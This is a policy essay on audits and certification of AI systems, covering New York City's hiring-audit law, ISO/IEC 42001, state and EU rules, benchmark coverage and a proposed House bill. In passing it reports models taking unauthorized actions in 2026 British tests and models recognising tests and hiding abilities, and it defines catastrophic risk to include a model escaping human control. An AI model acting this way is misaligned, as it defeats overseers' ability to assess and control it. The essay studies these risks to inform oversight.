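Very few employers published the required documents. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for them as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

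The other 95% may not have broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and only one will need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

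Critics had predicted this. In *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues examined the public comments on the city's draft rules and interviewed 17 people who worked with the law, many of them auditors. Software vendors had lobbied for narrow definitions. Civil society groups had warned that employers would use the test of whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision to exempt themselves, but the city kept the test.

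The published results are probably better than the typical ones. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors in the interviews thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with low ratios and later took it down.

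An employer that publishes a bad result may run a greater legal risk than one that publishes nothing. The fine for a single continuing violation can reach $547,500 a year, but a published low ratio could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more.

Some bad results did reach the public. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published by early November 2024 and found that 53% included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure because each audit contains many ratios, so a few low ones can be spread over many audits. But the collection covered only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

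### What the hiring audits could detect

Many of the published ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not give their sex. The true ratio would be 0.6 if all 50 were women the tool rejected, since it would have selected 45 of 150 women, and about 1.27 if all 50 were women it selected.

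Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share would be 28%. The worst case is unlikely, but even the milder assumption leaves many apparently good results in doubt.

Auditors may use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and 16% of the audit reports did. At least one audit used a random number generator to score imaginary applicants. That audit was compliance theater, because random scores will come out about equal for every group, however biased the actual tool is.

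Employers may also use an audit that pools data from several companies. Two employers can get very different results from the same tool by setting different cutoff scores, but a reader often can't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

Auditors also had difficulties with data. The law puts the duty on employers, but the vendors that sell the tools usually hold the information an auditor needs, and some were reluctant to release it. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split between men and women. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results".

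Employers choose and pay their auditors, as factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The law bars an auditor from having a financial stake in the employer or the tool, but is unclear on whether the auditor may also sell the client advice. Some companies did early audits in-house, on the theory that another department was independent. No one repeats a sample of the audits to check the figures.

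### Enforcement in New York City

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had also not received many complaints, but this is weak evidence of compliance because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

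People who tried to complain might not have reached the department. New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the department's first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called that enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

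The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 published audits that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible ones. If all of those are real, the department caught about 6% of the problems. Part of the failure was that its reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he also has a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. The studies of the law all date from a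 period when it was almost never enforced. When Gerchick and colleagues published theirs in mid-2025, they knew of no action against any employer. Stricter enforcement could improve the results, but it would not by itself remove employers' discretion to decide whether the law covers them.

The law did change some behavior. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That helped applicants only if the people who replaced the software were less biased, and the law does not require audits of them. Auditors also reported some encouraging effects, though they sell the audits: clients had begun to document their AI systems, and staff felt more entitled to question how the company used them.

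Nobody can tell whether discrimination fell. Researchers don't know which employers use the tools, so they can't compare employers that complied with those that didn't. They also can't easily follow the same employers over time. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of those successors reused data from the same period as the earlier reports.

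### ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

Companies can have their AI work certified under ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organizations published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, which covers how a company organizes its work. The company must assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. An article from CEPA, a policy institute, lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the certificate holders.

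An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for assessing the risk of hacking and has followed it. But the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. One company might decide not to release a model if skilled testers get past its safeguards in one attempt out of a thousand, while another accepts one in twenty. Both could record their reasons, review the decision on schedule and receive the same certificate.

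For this reason, the certificate is not evidence that a model behaves safely. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold it, and their models took unauthorized actions in the British tests of July 2026, but this does not imply that the certifiers made a mistake. The certificate also may not cover the whole company, since several large firms obtained it for only part of their AI operations.

Private certifiers, not the standards organizations, carry out the inspections, and the companies they assess pay them. A companion standard from 2025 sets requirements for these certifiers, and in January 2026 Britain's accreditation service approved the first certifier under its scheme. Accreditation should exclude incompetent certifiers, but an accredited certifier had certified the factory in Karachi that burned down.

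CEPA calls the certificate AI's first global "trust mark". The certificate is useful, but customers could easily mistake that label for a promise about the product. An executive at Synthesia, an AI video company, credits standards with giving it "structure around AI-specific risk management". A small company where nobody was responsible for AI risk before would probably gain the most, while developers with large safety teams may change little beyond their record-keeping. CEPA offers no before-and-after evidence for either group.

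### The graded White House commitments

The Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people attack their models in search of weaknesses, protect unreleased model weights from theft, and report publicly on what their models can do. The White House did not set up a system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

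In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on evidence the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure can be right. No company scored more than two points out of three, so the average would have been about 21% even if the other five had all scored two.

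Wang and colleagues counted only public disclosures, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights and had good reasons not to describe how. But the three companies with the highest scores on this commitment had said something publicly about their defenses, so it was possible to share some information safely.

High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them got credit automatically because they made no models that produce either. Some promises were worded so loosely that the scorers had to invent a standard. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Two people scored each item independently and agreed about three-quarters of the time before discussing their differences.

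The study didn't measure the companies' behavior before the commitments, so it can't show how much the commitments changed it. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. The clearest new action came in 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let the US government test their models. They were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with the government.

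### Safety frameworks in California and New York State

California has turned some of these promises into legal duties. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Each developer writes its own framework, including the tests it will run and the results it would consider concerning. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of serious safety incidents. The law protects employees who report dangers.

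The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own framework. For a company at the $500 million annual revenue threshold for these duties, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. A framework that engineers ignore is therefore a legal risk to the company, which is an improvement on a voluntary promise. But the company can reduce that risk by promising less, because a commitment to "consider appropriate safeguards" is much harder to break than a commitment to delay any model that fails a named test.

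Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety tests to steer lawmakers toward standards that the industry controls. They quote a 2024 response by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor later vetoed, in which he called the immaturity of AI testing "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". His argument has merit, since a law that locked in a poor test would invite compliance theater, but it also served Anthropic's interest in choosing its own tests. Yew and Judge do not claim that such tests are useless, and a test can be good for both safety and lobbying.

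New York State's RAISE Act has similar aims. It takes effect in January 2027 and covers developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to GLACIS (2026), a company that sells compliance services. New York cannot enforce the act before then, and Congress may intervene first, since the Senate draft under negotiation in September would override state AI laws. California's law has applied for only eleven months, which is too short to judge whether companies fear its penalties.

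### The European Union's delayed and active duties

The EU's AI Act treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk. Its provider must manage risks, check the quality of the training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, the provider does its own assessment and signs a declaration that the system complies. Outside certifiers assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

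New York City requires an outside auditor for hiring software, but the auditor examines only a few statistics. The EU will require a much broader assessment and usually let the vendor carry it out. One clear advantage of the EU's approach is that it puts the main duty on the company that has the data and can fix the tool.

Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The new date for AI built into regulated products is August 2, 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

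Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the requirements applied. This is a reasonable ground for delay, since assessors would otherwise have had to improvise a standard. However, people whom a high-risk system treats badly must wait longer for protection.

The first European standard for complying with the Act, which covers how providers organize and document their quality controls, appeared in July 2026. Once the European Commission recognizes it, authorities will presume that providers who follow it meet the corresponding legal requirements, though they can still challenge that presumption. If they rarely do, the paperwork could come to count as compliance, much as American judges came to accept employers' grievance procedures without examining them.

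The duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are further along. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Those with the most powerful models must assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They write a safety framework, test their models, and report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They continue this work after release, so the assessment should stay current when they update a model.

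The omnibus did not delay these duties. ComplexDiscovery reported that the AI Office's full enforcement role would still begin on August 2, 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus expanded that role. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. The power to evaluate models matters most because it means officials don't have to trust the developer's results. Four months is too short to tell whether developers have become more careful as a result.

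### Risks that common benchmarks leave untested

The scores usually published with a new model can't show that its developer has controlled these four risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They had a language model label each question with the abilities and tendencies that the EU's code tells developers to consider. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

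| Ability or tendency in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Attacking computer systems | 31 |
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

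The benchmarks cover even familiar problems less well than the large numbers at the top suggest. Most of the questions about made-up facts come from a general knowledge test, where any wrong answer counted as a fabrication. Nearly all the questions about bias come from a single benchmark.

The small numbers are approximate because the labeling model missed about a quarter of the ability labels that the experts assigned, so it may have found none where a few relevant questions exist. Correcting for this would not change the overall results much, since even 50 questions about hacking would be a tiny share of the total.

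The study is weaker evidence about developers' testing as a whole. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and did not examine the dangerous-capability tests that developers and governments run privately. The number of questions is also a poor measure of test quality, since one realistic attempt to break into a test network can reveal more than a thousand multiple-choice questions would. Their result still justifies concluding that an assessor who accepts scores on these six benchmarks as proof of safety has learned almost nothing about hacking, weapons or loss of control.

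Recent models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so even with better questions, a certificate based on tests may describe only how a model behaves during an assessment.

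## Rules designed to limit both failures

Detailed public rules restrain officials, because a company or a judge can check whether they followed them. But developers can also see from the rules exactly which document or score will be enough to pass. Secret tests and broad judgment are harder to prepare for, but officials can more easily turn them against a company they dislike.

The conflict is less severe than it looks, because a government needs to keep only the test questions secret. Those lose their value once developers have seen them. The government can publish the review's deadlines, its definition of the danger and any right of appeal without making them less useful.

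### A test with public criteria and secret items

Suppose a government wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network without human help. A public rule sets the tools, time and computing power each model gets, and counts a model as dangerous if it breaks into at least five of 20 simulated networks. Testers build 200 of these networks, keep them secret and draw 20 at random for each model. A panel of outside experts with security clearances can inspect the networks, the draw and the logs, and repeat part of the test. The panel then publishes a statement on whether the testers treated the model the same way as every other model.

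A developer can't train its model on networks it has never seen, but it knows which ability is being tested and can measure that ability on its own networks. If the model can break into 30 of the 200 networks, it has about a 16% chance of breaking into at least five in a random draw. If it can break into 80, the chance is about 96%. The test will sometimes misjudge a model, so it makes sense to repeat it with new networks when the score is close to five.

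If an official could choose the networks and knew from an earlier run which ones the model could beat, they could produce almost any result. Twenty networks picked from the weaker model's 30 successes would give it a perfect score, and 20 picked from the stronger model's 120 failures would give it zero. Outsiders would not notice, because they never see the networks. The panel's most useful job is therefore to confirm that the draw was random.

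This design has drawbacks. A developer that runs the test on its own computers can record it, so testers should use each network only once. At that rate, 200 networks would last for ten tests. Testing on government computers would make the networks last longer, but the developer would have to hand over its model weights. People qualified for the panel will often have worked for a developer or for the government. The panel also can't prevent a model from recognizing the test and hiding its ability.

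Somebody still has to decide that five is the right number. A public rule only ensures that they decide before they know whose model it will apply to. The June 2026 order keeps both the threshold and the test secret. If the threshold were published, a developer might aim just below it, but that would result in a less dangerous model if the test measures the real ability.

### Restraints on officials

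The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, contains several restraints of this kind. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers only "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped human control.

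An official who dislikes a model's essays about immigration would struggle to fit the complaint into that list. But Congress would have to amend the law to cover a new kind of danger, or many small harms that add up to a large one.

The bill allows the Commerce Secretary to suspend a model that poses an "imminent" catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "present or impending" one. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so the "imminent" requirement may limit the Secretary very little. The sections on assessment and emergency orders also do not prohibit officials from considering a model's political views, though one added sentence could do so.

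A ban on judging viewpoints would complicate the tests for harmful manipulation that the EU's code requires, because a manipulative message usually argues for something. Assessors could deal with this by repeating the test with the political cause reversed. If the verdict changes, they are probably judging the opinion rather than the manipulation.

An agency outside political control would be harder for a president to use against a critic. The House bill does not create one. It gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary before issuing an emergency order but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary could therefore overrule the technical staff, as Sebelius overruled the FDA on Plan B.

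The usual alternative is a commission with fixed terms, but the FCC has that structure, and it did not protect ABC. Requiring the testers to send their findings to Congress before the Secretary decides might help more, because legislators would know when the Secretary had overruled the testers. Full independence also has drawbacks, since voters have little control over commissioners who block useful models or approve dangerous ones, and intelligence agencies may hesitate to share secrets with them.

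The bill handles written reasons, deadlines and appeals far better than the government did in the summer of 2026. An emergency order must name the model, describe what creates the risk and state the criteria for ending the restriction. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.

| Step under the House bill | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company asks for a hearing on a provisional order | 10 days after receiving the order |
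| Secretary holds the hearing and rules, bearing the burden of proof | 30 days after the request |
| Provisional order lapses | 45 days after the company receives it, or sooner |
| Final order lapses | 90 days, renewable only on a new finding |
| Court sets a schedule for the company's lawsuit | 10 days after filing |

Judicial review comes too late, however. With one exception, no court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse instead, a court may never rule on it. The controls on Fable lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could begin and end without a judge examining it. The Secretary does not have to publish provisional orders, although congressional committees receive them within three days.

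The exception covers constitutional challenges to the emergency powers or to the Secretary's authority. A company that accuses the Secretary of using a valid power to punish its speech might not qualify. The exception falls well short of the *Freedman* safeguards, which required a film censor to license a film promptly or go to court. Congress could let a judge hear retaliation claims within days while the order stayed in force, which would add little danger in a real emergency.

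### Restraints on assessors

Under the House bill, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The organization reports at least every six months on whether the developer is controlling catastrophic risk. It must be independent of the AI industry to get a license, but the developer chooses it and will presumably pay it unless the regulations provide otherwise.

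Random assignment and payment from a common pool made auditors in Gujarat much more honest. Suppose the government has licensed four assessors, one of which passes everyone. A developer free to choose can hire the lenient one every time. If the government instead picks an assessor at random for each report, the chance of getting the lenient one four times in a row is 1 in 256.

The drawback is that each new assessor needs time to learn how a company works, and very few organizations could do this work. Assigning assessors for two years at a time would reduce the time spent learning, but a company would keep a lenient assessor for longer. The bill requires an annual study of whether the assessors are really independent, which will help only if Congress acts on it.

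Repeat checks after release would catch both careless assessors and models that have changed. The House bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce an earlier finding. An assessor must also report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds. But an official who can order extra assessments at any time can also use them to burden a particular company. If the law required repeat checks of a random fifth of all assessments, officials could not use those checks to target critics or spare allies.

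Incident data could eventually show whether assessments reduce harm. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States has no standardized, mandatory channel for reporting AI failures, although states such as California require some reports. The House bill would require developers to report critical incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours.

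The bill then makes the data hard to use. The Under Secretary's annual report to Congress would contain only anonymous, aggregated information, so readers could not compare models approved by different assessors. That comparison would also require data on how much people used each model. If good assessment halved the incident rate, researchers comparing two equally used groups of models would need about 70 incidents in total for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. All the largest developers would be under assessment at once, so the best comparison might be between strict and lenient assessors.

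Careful companies may report more incidents, so officials should be slow to punish a company for reporting many. Otherwise, companies will report fewer incidents without improving their models.

### Levels of assurance

Buyers usually cannot tell from a certificate how much the assessor could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to correct this.

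At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more internal information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable models, and that the leading developers reach level 2 soon. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

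Auditors would look at internal use of models as well as released products, and could interview staff and examine training processes and governance records. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when those assumptions no longer held. A developer that updated its model could not keep advertising an audit of the old version.

"Level 2" could become one more badge, and Brundage and colleagues warn against such a "checkbox exercise". They propose an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This body could take away a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. That approval would restrain the industry, but it would also give politicians a way to influence the standards.

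The least settled part of the proposal is how auditors would be paid. Its rules would require auditors to disclose financial ties, standardize their terms so that companies could not shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The proposal says other ways of paying auditors should be "urgently explored", but its executive summary does not choose one. The evidence from Gujarat suggests that this choice is the one most likely to determine whether the audits are honest.

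Its scope is also wide. Auditors would cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security and "emergent social phenomena" such as addiction to AI. People disagree about which social effects are harmful, so a legislature that made these audits compulsory could protect them from political influence by excluding that last category and leaving it to researchers.

### Private verification and Connecticut's pilot

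Dean Ball, who later criticized the government's informal licensing, proposes optional certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize several private bodies to certify developers, and these bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. As a reward for choosing certification, developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing their models.

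The plan helps against both failures. No official decides whether a particular model may be released, and a company that distrusts one certifier can go to another. Certifiers can also change their methods faster than a legislature can amend a law. Ball would have them examine the whole company, partly because models change almost weekly.

Certifiers competing for business can also become more lenient, and a developer that wrongly passed would gain legal protection. People harmed by misuse of its model would lose a claim against it even though the certificate meant nothing. Ball includes safeguards against such a "race to the bottom" and leaves the government in charge of authorization. These measures work only if the government finds the lenient certifiers before an accident happens.

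The plan could also become political. Ball designed it to address physical harm and loss of property, but would allow policymakers to add algorithmic bias, with matching protection from civil rights claims. Officials who authorized the certifiers could then favor those that shared their definition of bias.

Connecticut is about to test a much weaker version. Its legislators passed a pilot in 2026 as part of Senate Bill 5, which became law, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*. Later that year, they replaced the pilot's provisions with substantially similar ones in House Bill 5222, according to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). Senate Bill 5 had passed 32 to 4 in the Senate and 131 to 17 in the House, reports Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when his plan appeared.

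Under the pilot in Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five private verifiers from July 2027 to June 2030, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) analysis of the bill. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable, and how it will measure success. AI companies take part voluntarily.

A verified company gets no immunity. It may use its verification as evidence only when a private person sues over an injury or property damage, and only if the verifier checked for that kind of harm. It loses this right if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a required correction. The evidence is never admissible when the attorney general or a state agency brings the case.

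These limits make a false pass less harmful than under Ball's plan, but they also give companies little reason to join. Verifiers that set their own definition of acceptable risk might compete by making it lenient. The state's main safeguard is its power to remove a verifier whose process is misleading, or whose flawed methods let a verified model cause the harm that verification was supposed to prevent. It can also remove a verifier whose participation is not "in the public interest", the vague phrase that gave the FCC so much discretion.

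The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 18 months after it starts. By then the department could learn whether companies joined and whether verifiers demanded changes, but probably not whether serious accidents became less common.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certificates to also verify that an AI system does good. They argue that buyers currently can't tell careful companies from those that merely advertise care. But deciding what counts as a benefit will raise many more political questions for assessors than looking for stolen data or injuries.

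### Mandatory audits before release

The House bill requires developers to publish a report on each new model by the time they release it, but up to six months can pass between the outside assessor's reports. A stricter rule would forbid developers to release a model until an independent auditor had examined it.

Audits before release matter most for open-weight models, which developers cannot recall after release. The best objection is that audits delay updates, some of which may fix security flaws. If an audit takes six weeks and a company updates its model every two weeks, three updates will be waiting by the time the first audit ends. Legislators could reduce these delays by requiring audits only for newly trained models and major new abilities, and by exempting urgent fixes.

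Whoever controls the audit can also delay it for political ends. A deadline after which the company may release the model would make this harder, but an overworked auditor might then let a dangerous model through by default. A short extension that only a judge could grant would limit both risks.

An audit tied to release misses what a company does with a model before selling it. The House bill and *Frontier AI Auditing* both cover internal use, which is better for a model that could do damage from inside the company.

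### A regime set by Congress

Critics of the unpublished federal framework want Congress to define the government's powers. The House bill would do so and make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model as an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another improvised use of export controls on those grounds. An official could still cite a different reason, and courts can do little when a company complies with an informal request out of fear.

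The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and went to committee on July 23. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Stan reports that the Senate draft under negotiation that month would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. A duty of care is generally a legal duty to take reasonable steps against harm.

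Both would override state laws. Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would override state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, such as California's SB 53, but not laws protecting minors, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes audits and employs Brundage, praised the narrower override and the "strong auditing provisions".

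Opponents can reasonably suspect regulatory capture by large firms. OpenAI supports the measure, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In June, the company had published a plan to write state safety laws into federal law and then block the states from acting (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Complying with one federal rule costs a large company less than complying with many state rules, but if the federal rule were weak, states would be unable to fill the gaps.

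The bill's defenders can reply that its heaviest duties fall only on the largest developers. Officials may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could not extend those duties to a small company they disliked. They also could not require outside verification of a dangerous model from a developer below the thresholds. Defenders would find it harder to answer the concern that developers could capture the content of the rules, since developers write their own safety frameworks and choose their assessors.

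In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) objects that oversight under the bill begins too late because the bill lacks truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. Assessors would have access to a company's records, but this wouldn't help if the company hadn't recorded its decisions. Requiring companies to log each release decision, including who objected, would be an easy improvement.

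The bill also makes assessors immune from lawsuits unless their willful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, most firms might refuse the work because one catastrophe could bankrupt them. But immunity removes a reason to be careful, so the bill relies instead on the threat of losing a license. Officials must revoke an assessor's license if models it approved prove unsafe and it had not warned of the problem.

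### Liability and voluntary testing

A government could let companies release models without permission and rely on lawsuits after harm occurs, as Lyons prefers. Officials could not then block a release, and a company could not satisfy a court merely by holding a certificate, provided the judge examined the basis for it.

Liability works poorly when the damage could exceed what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the company can lose only the $5 billion it has, so its expected loss is $50 million. It would therefore expect to lose money on a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $500 million in expected damage.

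Compulsory insurance could narrow that gap if insurers offered enough cover and charged careless developers more. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require companies that sell to the state to carry explicit coverage. Lawsuits can also be political, as Missouri's threats over the ranking of presidents showed, but an official who sues must at least persuade a court.

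Voluntary testing can run alongside liability and give developers early warning of a problem, but a company can decline the test or ignore a bad result. Publishing the results would put some pressure on companies that take part, though it might discourage others from joining. Congress could forbid officials to punish a company for declining. That would keep the testing voluntary, but the developers with the most to hide could still avoid it.
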